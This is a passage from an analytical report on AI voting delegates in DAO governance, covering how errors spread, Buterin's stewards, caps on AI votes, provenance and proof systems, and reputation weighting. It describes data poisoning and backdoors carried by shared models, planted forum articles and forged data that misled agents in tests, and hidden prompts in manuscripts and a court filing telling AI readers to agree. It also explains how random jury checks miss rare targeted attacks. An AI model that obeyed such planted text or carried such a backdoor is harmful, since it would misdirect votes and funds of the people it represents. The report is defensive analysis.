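Capponi and colleagues also checked what happened to prices and deposits after the votes. For three of the four types of proposal, the token's price rose after 46% to 52% of the decisions DAO-AI endorsed. For the fourth type, proposals with several options and no change, it rose after 32%. They conclude that DAO-AI's decisions are economically valid and not random. But prices would rise about half the time by chance, and DAO-AI endorsed nearly the same decisions as the human voters, so its figures were almost certain to be similar to theirs.

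### Prices from after the vote

DAO-AI's market window includes information from after the vote. The market program compares average prices over the three days before an event with those over the three days after it. The study variously places this window around the proposal, the voting period and the outcome, but its formulas always use prices from the days after the event. Its instructions limit the model to forum comments posted before voting ended but set no such limit for market data.

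Some of the voting measures have a similar problem, because nobody can calculate their final values until voting ends. The spike index divides by the winning option's total, and another measure counts how many votes after a spike went to the winner.

According to the system's description, the model uses both kinds of data to decide. The 92.45% figure is therefore not a clean test of whether DAO-AI could advise voters in time. The leak probably made little difference to the score, because the run that used only starting information reached 91.68%. Even that run isn't fully protected from leaks, since GPT-4o-mini may have learned the results of older votes during training. A live delegate would need a data window that closed when it voted.

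### How one mistake reaches many votes

An error in one delegate's recommendation may change nothing if other voters judge the proposal for themselves. Copying, shared models and retraining can each spread the error to more votes.

Copying depends on voters seeing early results. Suppose delegates vote in turn, with one vote each, and each would judge correctly 60% of the time if it ignored the others. They use their own judgement until one side is two votes ahead, and every later delegate copies that side. The wrong side then wins about 31% of the time, compared with about 2% in a majority vote of 101 such delegates voting independently. An attacker who casts one false vote at the start raises the failure rate from 31% to 58%, and two false votes at the start guarantee the wrong result.

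Hiding votes until voting ends prevents voters from copying each other. Xia and colleagues describe a proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8033, in which a council of AI agents submits sealed answers and reveals them later. The agents can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same model or source.

Suppose 1,000 delegates have one vote each, and each has a 10% chance of being misled. If their failures are independent, about 100 will err, and nearly always between 70 and 130. If they can only be misled together, by one shared failure, there is a 90% chance that none will err and a 10% chance that all 1,000 will. The average number of wrong votes is 100 in both cases. But 100 wrong votes can reverse a result only when the margin is less than 200, while 1,000 wrong votes always decide it.

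Shared failures also make attacks easier. An attacker has to find something that works on hundreds of delegates if they decide independently, but a single post may be enough if they all use the same model and read the same forum. In the security tests, a single planted article could be enough.

Personal delegates would be only partly independent. Each user's messages would give their delegate different preferences, so delegates might disagree about whether a DAO should spend more on marketing. But they would all read the same claim that a contractor finished last year's work on time. If the delegates used the same base model, they could also share a backdoor that personal training failed to remove.

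The third way for an error to spread takes longer. A DAO's past votes are natural training data for its next delegate, so a decision input can become a training input. Let s be the bias that manipulation adds in each round of training, and r the fraction of the existing bias that survives into the next model:

next bias = s + r × current bias

If each new model adds a bias s and keeps a fraction r of the old bias, the total bias approaches s / (1 − r). For example, if manipulation makes each new model 2 percentage points more likely to support a certain contractor, the total approaches 4 points when half the old bias survives and 20 points when 90% survives. Nobody has measured r for governance models, so these numbers only illustrate how much r matters.

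DAO-AI can repeat old errors without retraining because it retrieves past proposals as lessons. Its instructions tell the model to treat a fall in price or deposits after a vote as a sign of failure. Yet prices rose after only 45.7% of two-option decisions on proposals for change, so this rule would class more than half of them as failures regardless of merit. A whale could also make a bad decision look like a successful precedent by buying tokens after winning the vote.

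### Buterin's personal stewards

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed giving each DAO member a personal AI delegate, or steward. As Rodrigues (2026) reports in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*, the steward would learn from its user's past messages and stated values, vote on routine matters and refer important ones to the user. Buterin argued that a DAO faces thousands of decisions in many fields, and that most people lack the time or skill to master even one field.

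The proposal aims to replace the delegates who now vote for inactive members. Delegation raises participation, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that it can create new whales. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) describes how this happens. Websites such as Tally let holders sort delegates by voting power, number of supporters or at random, but offered little help in finding one who shared their views. Holders who pick from the top of a ranked list give the largest delegates even more voting power. Yellow's *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder* presents stewards as a way to handle more decisions without giving professional delegates long-term control.

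The argument that stewards would dilute whales' voting power depends on turnout. Suppose a whale casts 4 million of 8 million votes, or half the total. If stewards then vote another 32 million tokens whose owners had never taken part, the whale's share falls to 10%. At BonkDAO, stewards acting for holders of just over 1% of the supply could have outvoted the tokens the attacker used.

Buterin also wants votes to be anonymous. Stewards would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet address or their choice. This would make it harder for small holders to copy whales, and for a briber to check that a voter had voted as promised. Private data, such as job applications, would stay inside secure hardware or a protocol that lets several computers process it without any of them seeing all of it.

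Anonymous voting is harder when tokens determine voting weight. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that simply adapting existing private voting systems to token votes can expose voters to attacks on their privacy. For example, if a public running total rises by 6,000,137 votes, anyone who knows which wallet holds that many tokens can guess who voted and how.

The most basic objection is that stewards for token holders don't change token weights. Stewards can reduce a whale's share of the votes cast, but never below its share of the tokens that can vote. In the European Central Bank study of four DAOs, the 100 largest addresses held more than 80% of the tokens. Stewards voting for every other address would have controlled less than 20%, and whales can use stewards too.

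A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, argues that people should express their values directly rather than have a steward interpret them. It proposes BeTrueCore, a system in which people vote themselves and nobody sees interim results. Hiding those results would prevent copying, but the system exists only as a design. Participants would also have to make seven decisions a day, which is a lot for people who already ignore most votes.

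A whale with enough votes to decide whether a DAO accepts a proposal can exploit the prediction markets that Buterin suggests for filtering out bad proposals. In these markets, agents bet on whether the DAO will accept a proposal, so that good predictions earn money and spam loses it. The whale can bet on the result it intends to produce. If a contract that pays $1 on acceptance costs 30 cents, the whale makes 70 cents on each one by voting the proposal through. Other agents would then profit from predicting the whale's vote, whether or not the proposal was any good.

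Stewards could also concentrate voting power in a single model instead of a single person. In the turnout example, stewards cast 32 million of the 40 million votes. If stewards using the same model cast half of those 32 million, a failure in that model could misdirect 16 million votes, four times as many as the whale has.

### Using different models

If users choose from several models, one failure will affect fewer votes. Suppose the 1,000 equal delegates split evenly among five models, each with an independent 10% chance of failure. A wrong majority then requires at least three models to fail. The chance of that is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single shared model.

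That improvement disappears if the models share a source. If a forged forum record has a 5% chance of misleading all five, the chance of a wrong majority is at least 5%. The improvement also shrinks if one model is much more popular than the others. When 60% of delegates use the same model, its failure alone creates a wrong majority. Users tend to choose whatever is best or cheapest, so a DAO can't assume an even split.

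Capponi and colleagues list their reliance on one main model as a limitation and plan to compare and combine several. This work would be most useful if it measured both each model's accuracy and how often the models failed on the same proposals.

### Capping AI voting power

Xia and colleagues' suggested cap on the share of votes that AI agents hold would limit the damage from a shared failure. If AI delegates cast a share a of the votes and all of them err, the right side still wins as long as its support among the remaining voters exceeds:

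0.5 / (1 − a)

If AI delegates hold 10% of the vote and all make the same mistake, the correct side needs about 56% of the human votes to win. It needs 63% if they hold 20%, and 75% if they hold one third. Once they hold half the vote, people can't outvote them. A cap of 10% or 20% would therefore protect decisions where people clearly favour the correct side, but not close ones.

A cap also removes much of the benefit stewards are supposed to bring. If the DAO in the turnout example limited AI votes to 20% of the total, it could count only 2 million of the stewards' 32 million votes. The whale would then have 4 million of the 10 million votes counted, or 40%, instead of 10%.

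There is also no reliable way to enforce a cap. Xia and colleagues describe proposed standards that let agents register an identity on the blockchain, but registration identifies only agents whose owners want to declare them, and a cap would give owners a reason not to. Only 2 of the 13 standards written specifically for AI agents have reached their final form. The anonymity Buterin proposes would make undeclared agents harder to find, so a DAO that adopted his stewards would have trouble adding a cap.

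### An open market checked by a jury

In September 2025, Buterin warned against letting a single AI model allocate funds and recommended info finance, an alternative he had proposed in 2024. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* describes a market to which any developer can contribute a model. Anyone can trigger a spot check, and a human jury then judges the model's answer. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, Buterin expects this to provide a variety of models and reward developers and outsiders for finding faults quickly.

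Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the blockchain project EigenLayer, doubted that such a market could guide public funding. A market on an election eventually has a correct result, but there may never be an objective answer to which project most deserved a grant. Buterin could reply that a jury only needs to judge the model's reasoning on the available evidence. The jury's verdict would give the market a result to settle on, but the market would then be only as reliable as the jurors. They could read the same false claims as the model, and if token holders appointed them, whales would influence the jury too.

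Random checks also usually miss rare, targeted attacks. If a jury reviews a random 5% of decisions, it will almost certainly see at least one of 100 biased decisions, but if the model's only bad decision is to approve one large payment, the chance of catching it is only 5%. Letting anyone trigger a check helps if somebody notices the payment. The DAO could also send every large payment to the jury, provided a delay holds the money until the jury decides.

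Kannan thought developers would solve jailbreaks fairly quickly, and a year later he looks partly right. In the data-injection tests, GPT-5.2 obeyed almost none of the instructions planted in outside text, but it accepted forged data about half the time. A jury would still be useful against forged data if its members checked the facts independently.

### Returning important votes to the user

Sending important votes back to people limits what a misled steward can do, but something has to decide which votes are important. If the steward decides, text that misleads it about a proposal could also cause it to classify the proposal as routine. Fixed rules are safer: a program could return every vote on a proposal to spend more than a set amount, change the voting rules or replace the DAO's code.

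A separate ForkLog article on governance in 2026 takes a similar view. It recommends writing a delegate's limits into its software and treating human intervention as normal, and it expects treasury decisions to cause the most trouble. Human intervention depends on people considering each request and answering it. ForkLog quotes Eito Miyamura, whose demonstration prompted Buterin's warning, as saying that decision fatigue is a real problem and that people often trust AI blindly and press "confirm" automatically. Others will not answer at all. In the turnout example, if the stewards referred a vote to their users and the owners of only a tenth of those users' tokens replied, the whale's share would return to 36%.

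| Arrangement | Votes counted | Whale's share |
|---|---|---|
| No stewards | 8 million | 50% |
| Stewards vote freely | 40 million | 10% |
| AI votes capped at 20% of the total | 10 million | 40% |
| Vote returned to users, a tenth of their tokens vote | 11.2 million | 36% |

So whales would regain influence in the votes that matter most. A DAO could require a higher quorum for returned votes, so that too few replies would block a proposal, but this would sometimes block good proposals. It could instead let the steward vote after a deadline unless its user objects. This would keep turnout high, but misled stewards would then cast the votes of users who didn't reply.

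### Known cases

A brief search of news reports found no case of a poisoned AI delegate changing a binding vote. One may still have happened, but there have been few opportunities because few DAOs let AI models vote. Event Horizon's agents, one example, soon lost most of their voting power. The Grok theft moved real money but didn't involve a vote.

Elsewhere, people do plant text when they expect a model to judge them. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* collects several examples. In 2025, Zhicheng Lin identified 18 academic manuscripts with hidden prompts, some of which instructed AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. A May 2026 study of 196,682 CVs found hidden prompts in about 1%. Two months later, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion containing tiny white text that instructed AI models to agree with it,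 and the court sanctioned him.

These cases show that applicants will try to influence a model when they have something to gain, as Buterin predicted for public funding, but not how often the attempts worked. It would also be hard to tell whether an attempt had worked in a DAO, because a poisoned vote looks like any other vote on the blockchain. An investigator would need the exact text the delegate read and the version of the model it used, and would have to rerun the decision without the suspect text.

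## What data provenance can and cannot prove

Provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and how it changed, can supply the evidence needed to investigate a suspicious vote. It can also stop some attacks earlier, because software can reject altered data before a model trains on or reads it.

### One record from creation to use

Suppose a contractor posts a report on a DAO's forum saying that it finished last year's work on time. A developer later adds the report to an AI delegate's training data, and the delegate also retrieves it when the contractor asks for more money. Full provenance for this report would take four steps:

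1. The contractor's software computes a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text. Changing one letter produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
2. The contractor signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
3. The forum adds the hash and signature to a log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would change every later one. If somebody corrects the report, they sign the new version and the log keeps both.
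4. Before training or voting, software hashes the report again, compares the result with the log and checks the signatures.

| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The text is the same as when somebody hashed it | Who wrote it, and when |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved this text | Who holds the key, and whether they stole it |
| Log | The order of the versions, and that nobody has since altered or removed one | Anything that happened before the first entry |
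| Check before use | The text going into the model matches the log | Whether the text is true |

Whoever runs the log could still rewrite all of it and recompute every hash. Publishing the latest hash on a blockchain lets others detect this, because they then hold a copy of the original hash that the rewritten log won't match.

For a large archive, software can repeatedly combine the records' hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. A developer who publishes that hash before training can't later swap the dataset without detection. Proving that one record belongs to an archive of a million takes about 20 hashes.

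These checks apply only to the text, so a model may still misread one signed comment as two, as agents did in the data-injection study.

### The 2025 government guidance

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends much the same process. Organisations should sign original data, have each editor sign their own changes, and keep an append-only log. If the database fails its check before a training run, they should abort the run and audit the data.

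The guidance describes an attack that hashes can stop. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses whose domains can expire. An attacker who buys expired domains can replace the images after the curator has checked them. Buying enough domains to poison a collection often costs about $1,000, and could cost as little as $60 for the COYO-700M collection. If the curator stores a hash of each image with its address, anyone downloading the collection can discard any image that has changed.

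Hashes don't help if the data was poisoned before the curator computed them. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to undo them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends collecting pages in random order or holding edits for review before each snapshot. A DAO that retrains its delegate on forum posts at a fixed time each month would have the same weakness.

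The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples if there are few of them, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may not help and can even backfire.

The advice on signatures also depends on certificate authorities, which are companies or agencies that confirm who owns a key. An open DAO usually has nobody in that role, so it must find another way to decide which signers to trust.

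### Content credentials and lineage records

Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a photo, video or other file. They can record who made the file, with what tools, and what edits followed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the technical standard for them.

A contractor could use credentials to show that a photo of newly installed equipment came from a particular camera on a particular day. This would make it harder to pass off an old or edited photo as genuine, but it wouldn't show that the equipment works. According to the NSA guidance, the metadata alone cannot establish that content is true. Missing credentials don't prove much either, since anyone can copy an image without its metadata and many honest people never add credentials.

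A lineage record connects each item to the datasets that include it, the models trained on those datasets, and any later models built from them. It matters most to a DAO that fine-tunes somebody else's model, because poison in the original model can carry over. The guidance tells buyers to ask for certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised material, but a supplier who never looked for poison could honestly certify this.

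### Hardware attestation

A log can show that a developer had an approved model and a clean dataset, but not that they used them. One way to prove use is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. If the program also hashes the model and its input, a user can check the program, model and input.

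Protected hardware is fast enough for ordinary use. *Toward Web 4.0* cites work that cut the running time of an image classifier inside Intel's SGX from 26 times normal to 1.09 times. The paper describes such hardware as the form of verification that industry has adopted most widely. For example, bAI Fund's AI agents carry out all their fund operations inside it.

The user has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. Researchers have broken SGX with side-channel attacks, which use clues such as timing or memory use to uncover secrets. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a report for a program that never ran. Open networks are especially exposed because the person with a reason to cheat may own the machine and have unlimited time to tamper with it. If hundreds of delegates relied on the same type of chip, a single flaw in it would make all their reports less trustworthy.

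### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in a chip maker with trust in mathematics. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights (its parameters) without revealing them. For each answer y, it then proves that:

y = F(W, x, r)

F is the model's computation, W the committed weights, x the prompt, and r the random seed used to choose words.

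Most of this computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets someone verify a sum without adding it up. The prover expresses the sum's 2ⁿ terms as the values of a polynomial g(x₁, …, xₙ) when every variable is 0 or 1. In the first round, the prover sums g over the 0 and 1 values of every variable except x₁ and sends the result, a polynomial s₁. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed total, then picks a random number r₁ and asks the prover to justify s₁(r₁) in the same way.

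Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A prover who claims a false total has to send a false polynomial, which agrees with the true one at very few points, so checking the polynomial at a random point almost always reveals the error. For steps that are awkward to write as arithmetic, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a published table.

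*DiFR* (November 2025) described such proofs as impractical for real services, largely because of the amount of computation required by a system called zkLLM. The computation needed has since fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a much faster system and describes a competing one, Anthropic's FlashProve. The table also includes figures for zkLLM from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Each system ran on a single graphics processor, though not the same type.

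| System | Model size | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, but a delay of minutes hardly matters in a governance vote that lasts days. Solberg puts the price of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so a delegate could prove 1,000 recommendations of that length for about $64. A long forum thread would cost more because it takes longer to prove; 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds.

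The proof requires a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different runs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version's first choice of next word matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Sable's proofs also reveal a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a private model. This doesn't matter for a DAO using a model that anyone can download.

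According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only one word or part of a word at a time, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. A recommendation to "approve the payment if the audit is complete" could therefore pass as "approve the payment".

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a valid proof ties an answer to whatever weights the provider committed to, even if no one else has examined them. If those weights contain a backdoor, the proof confirms that the backdoored model ran correctly. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) explicitly excludes data poisoning from what its proofs cover.

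A DAO could also use optimistic checking, which accepts an answer unless somebody reruns the model and disputes it. *Toward Web 4.0* cites a system that did this for models with 7 billion parameters on ordinary PCs. The approach suits a DAO with a timelock, since challengers can check the answer during the delay. Optimistic checking needs at least one honest challenger and a model that gives exactly the same answer on different machines.

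### Proofs of training

Proving how a model was trained is harder, because the proof must cover every adjustment to its parameters. VeriLoRA reduces the work by proving only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Kaizen and ZkAudit prove ordinary training steps on small image classifiers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the finished model's test score instead of the training steps.

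| System | Model size | Proving time | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step | The committed data produced the committed model |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | Each step followed the stated training method |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step | Each fine-tuning step used the committed data and weights |
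| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds in total | The finished model reached a stated score |

A DAO can prove what it added to a model, but not what the original developer trained it on, because proving a full training run would take too long. At 249 seconds a step, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take 69 hours, which is feasible for a DAO that updates its delegate a few times a year. Proving 100,000 steps of training from scratch at Kaizen's speed would take 2.8 years, even for a network about a thousand times smaller than a modest language model.

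According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, ZkAudit also lets an auditor request any calculation on the committed data after training and receive the result with a proof. For example, an auditor could count the records from a suspicious account without seeing anybody else's. *ZKPROV* (2025) needs less computation because it ties a model to a dataset signed by an authority but does not prove each training step.

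With zkLLMPoT, the auditor chooses the test only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer can't tune the model to the questions. The test could reveal whether a delegate generally favours one contractor. It is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test would have to include the trigger, which the auditor doesn't know. The published proof times are sums of separately measured operations on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer.

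### Perfect records of false claims

Suppose the contractor's report is false, and the DAO has used every method described so far. The delegate's recommendation to pay is still wrong, even though the signature is valid, the log is complete, the developer has proved that the delegate was trained on the report, and another proof shows that the delegate read it before making the recommendation.

Provenance can prove where data came from and that it has not been altered, but not that it is true or was submitted in good faith. A bought vote on a public ledger has perfect provenance, as BonkDAO's attacker showed. Clean-label poisoned data passes the same checks, and so do Sybil accounts, since each one can have its own valid key.

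### After a bad source comes to light

Provenance is more useful once somebody has identified a bad source. Lineage records show which datasets contain its material and which models trained on them. Without such records, a developer might have to discard a whole dataset or guess which parts to keep.

Removing only some of the poisoned data can still help. If an attacker planted 250 posts from separate accounts and investigators traced and removed 150, a model retrained on the remaining data might not learn the backdoor, since 100 poisoned documents were too few to implant one in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

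Deleting poisoned records doesn't change a model already trained on them, so the developer has to retrain it from a copy saved before the first poisoned record. But developers usually shuffle their data. With 250 poisoned records at random positions, the first would appear on average after 0.4% of training, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of it. A delegate that learns from new forum posts each month is easier to repair, because the developer can go back to the copy saved after the last clean month.

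Researchers are also working on "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove the influence of particular data without fully retraining a model. In the memorandum *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) describes both these methods and those for identifying who carried out an attack as immature and costly. Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to plan how they will operate when they can't fully trust their data.

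Retraining can't reverse a payment, but a log of what the delegate read lets the DAO find every decision that relied on the bad source and rerun each one without it. This works best when the model gives repeatable answers, as Sable's whole-number version does.

Signatures also help assign responsibility. The contractor can't easily deny having signed a false report, and the DAO can use the signed report as grounds to withhold payment or take legal action. But the contractor may claim that somebody stole the key, and an anonymous author can abandon one key and create another.

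### Anonymity and privacy

Provenance is most useful when a contributor signs everything with the same key, but this also links all their contributions. If one contribution reveals who they are, the rest can be traced to them too. Someone who wants to report misconduct by a large token holder may then stay silent. Requiring verified identities would also exclude people who can't or won't supply documents.

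Using a new key for each post prevents an author's posts from being linked, but it also prevents the DAO from removing everything by that author. As a compromise, a contributor can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they belong to an approved group, such as a set of hospitals, without revealing which member they are. But if one hospital submits poisoned data, the others may have to either give up their anonymity or accept the removal of the whole group's data.

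Permanent logs also conflict with requests to delete personal information. The NSA guidance recommends append-only databases where feasible, but accepts that organisations may need to delete old material. A DAO can keep the records off the blockchain and put only their hashes on it. Short records need extra protection, because anyone can hash all five possible answers to a one-to-five rating and see which one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, and if the DAO deletes that number along with the record, nobody can use the remaining hash to guess the rating.

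Audits can also expose private data. Liang and colleagues note that an auditor can measure a model's loss on a single text, and that an unusually low loss suggests the model has memorised it. This test could help confirm that a planted post reached the training data, but it could also reveal that a model had trained on someone's private message.

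## Weighting contributors by reputation

A system can use a signed record to check how each contributor's earlier work turned out, and give reliable contributors more influence instead of counting every account or token equally. A reputation weight is the influence a participant has because of their past conduct or other people's trust in them.

### From past conduct to present influence

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, turns individual opinions into a shared score. Each participant counts their good dealings with every other participant, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative total as zero. They then divide each total by the sum of their totals, so that everyone has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. Participant i's reputation, t_i, is:

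t_i = (1 − a) × Σ_j (c_ji × t_j) + a × p_i

Here c_ji is the share of j's trust that goes to i. Multiplying it by j's own reputation, t_j, makes the opinions of trusted participants count for more. The designers also choose some participants to trust from the start. Participant i's share of this starting trust is p_i, and a sets how much starting trust counts. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

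Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara hand out their trust as follows:

| | To Ana | To Ben | To Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ana | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| From Ben | 1 | – | 0 |
| From Cara | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

If a is 0.2 and Ana has all the starting trust, the scores settle at 53.6% for Ana, 37.8% for Ben and 8.6% for Cara. Cara scores low because her only support is a fifth of Ana's trust. A DAO could use these percentages as voting weights, or a developer could use them to weight each person's data in training.

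### Trust scores in shared training

FLTrust weights each contributor's update by its similarity to one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. A contributor's trust score is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server scales all the updates to the length of its own, so nobody gains by sending a huge one, and averages them using the trust scores as weights. If three contributors have cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and −1, their weights are 57%, 43% and zero.

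FLTrust keeps no history, so a contributor's past record does not affect its weight. Its protection also depends on what the trusted data can reveal. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who flip a sensitive attribute in their data, such as a person's sex, to make the model treat groups differently, while they or their allies add noise to reduce its accuracy. The paper reports that existing defences fail against this combination. Its proposed defence, also called GuardFed, scores each update for fairness as well as for its distance from a trusted model.

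FoolsGold adds up each contributor's updates over many rounds and reduces the weight of contributors whose totals point in nearly the same direction. The reasoning is that one person's false accounts all push towards the same goal, whereas honest people's data differ. In a simplified version, a contributor's weight is 1 minus their highest similarity to anyone else. Two false accounts with a similarity of 0.95 would each have a weight of 0.05, while an honest contributor whose closest match is 0.3 would have a weight of 0.7.

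FoolsGold gives less weight to contributors whose updates are similar, which is almost the reverse of Krum, which treats the most typical update as the safest. FoolsGold can therefore penalise two honest hospitals that treat similar patients. It also has nothing to compare when an attacker uses only one account, and an attacker with several accounts can make their updates less alike by adding different noise to each.

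### Vouching and limited influence in Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to produce public recommendations. It gives initial trust to people with email addresses from organisations it recognises, and these people can vouch for others. Accounts that nobody vouches for have little influence.

Tournesol also limits how far any one person can move a video's score. In simplified form, the score is the value of z that minimises:

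z² / (2W) + Σ w_n × |z − x_n|

Here x_n is the score rater n gives the video, w_n is that rater's voting weight, and W is a limit the designers choose. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and the second pulls it towards the median. Adding or removing a rater with weight w can move z by at most W × w, however extreme their score.

Suppose W is 0.1, so a rater with a weight of 1 can move a video's score by at most 0.1. If ten such raters each give a video 5 points, its score is only 1. A hostile rater who gives it −10 lowers the score to 0.9. With 100 favourable raters the score reaches 5, and a single hostile rater can't move it. The drawback is that good videos with few raters stay close to zero. The limit also applies to each account, so it protects Tournesol only if one person can't collect vouches for many accounts.

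### Agreement between opponents in Community Notes

On X, volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Community Notes, the system that decides which notes to display, favours those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Meta uses a similar algorithm. It predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is a particular rater's leniency. f_u is the rater's viewpoint, inferred entirely from their past ratings, and f_n is the note's slant. The note's helpfulness, i_n, is the support that the other terms don't explain. X generally displays a note only if i_n exceeds 0.40.

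The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on slant, so the algorithm tends to attribute support to shared opinions rather than helpfulness. For example, a note might have an average number of ratings, all of them "helpful" and from raters of average leniency. With μ at 0.17, the note's helpfulness is about 0.35 if every rater has a viewpoint of 0.5, and X doesn't display it. If half the raters have a viewpoint of 0.5 and half have −0.5, its helpfulness is 0.72.

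An attacker can imitate this agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 false accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen viewpoint. The accounts' viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. They could then all rate one target note helpful, and the algorithm would treat this as agreement between accounts with opposing viewpoints.

Selvam and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten ratings could push 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold if viewpoints could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, or 7.0% if viewpoints were limited to the range that the simulated accounts actually reached. Among all notes below the threshold, the figures were 31.6% and 27.2%, respectively.

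They estimate that the attack costs $30.50 per note, with $30 for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each and 50 cents for the labour of rating. The estimate leaves out the 100 earlier ratings per account, which would add about $50 at the same wage, though the attacker could reuse the accounts. The attack can also work in reverse, to remove a note that X already displays.

X already had defences beyond this core algorithm, including checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. It has since added another, which recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X asked for, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1% of raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost roughly $3,000. The study didn't test the attack against the complete system. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes.

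Suppressing notes on a large scale takes many more people. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) ran X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom coordinated to mark helpful notes with a particular slant as unhelpful. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, they suppressed every helpful note with that slant without affecting other notes. In more polarised or biased populations, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. X had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. The simulated attackers chose notes at random and tried to suppress a whole category, whereas an attacker targeting one note can concentrate every rating on it.

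Community Notes also filters raters by their records, ignoring anyone whose ratings match the final outcomes less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter removed most bad raters when they were rare. Once about 12% of raters were marking down every helpful note, even without coordinating, their ratings changed the final outcomes. The filter then treated them as reliable, and no helpful notes appeared.

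*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later disappeared. After X displayed a note, raters whose views differed from its author's rated it more negatively. This could be coordinated suppression, but ordinary partisans seeing the note for the first time would produce the same pattern.

### Stake as reputation in Bittensor

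Bittensor is a network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, for AI work. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), it had 128 subnets in March 2026, each devoted to a task such as generating text or images and limited to 256 participants at a time. Miners do the work and validators score it. Each group receives 41% of the new tokens a subnet earns, and the subnet's owner receives the remaining 18%.

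*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains how the network combines validators' scores. For each miner, the network sets a limit at the highest score that validators with at least half the stake have matched or exceeded. It reduces any higher score to that limit, then averages the scores, weighted by stake. Suppose validators with 30%, 30% and 40% of the stake give a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The limit is 0.3, so the 0.9 becomes 0.3 and the average is 0.27. If the third validator's stake rises to 50% and the others have 25% each, the limit becomes 0.9 and the average more than doubles, to 0.575.

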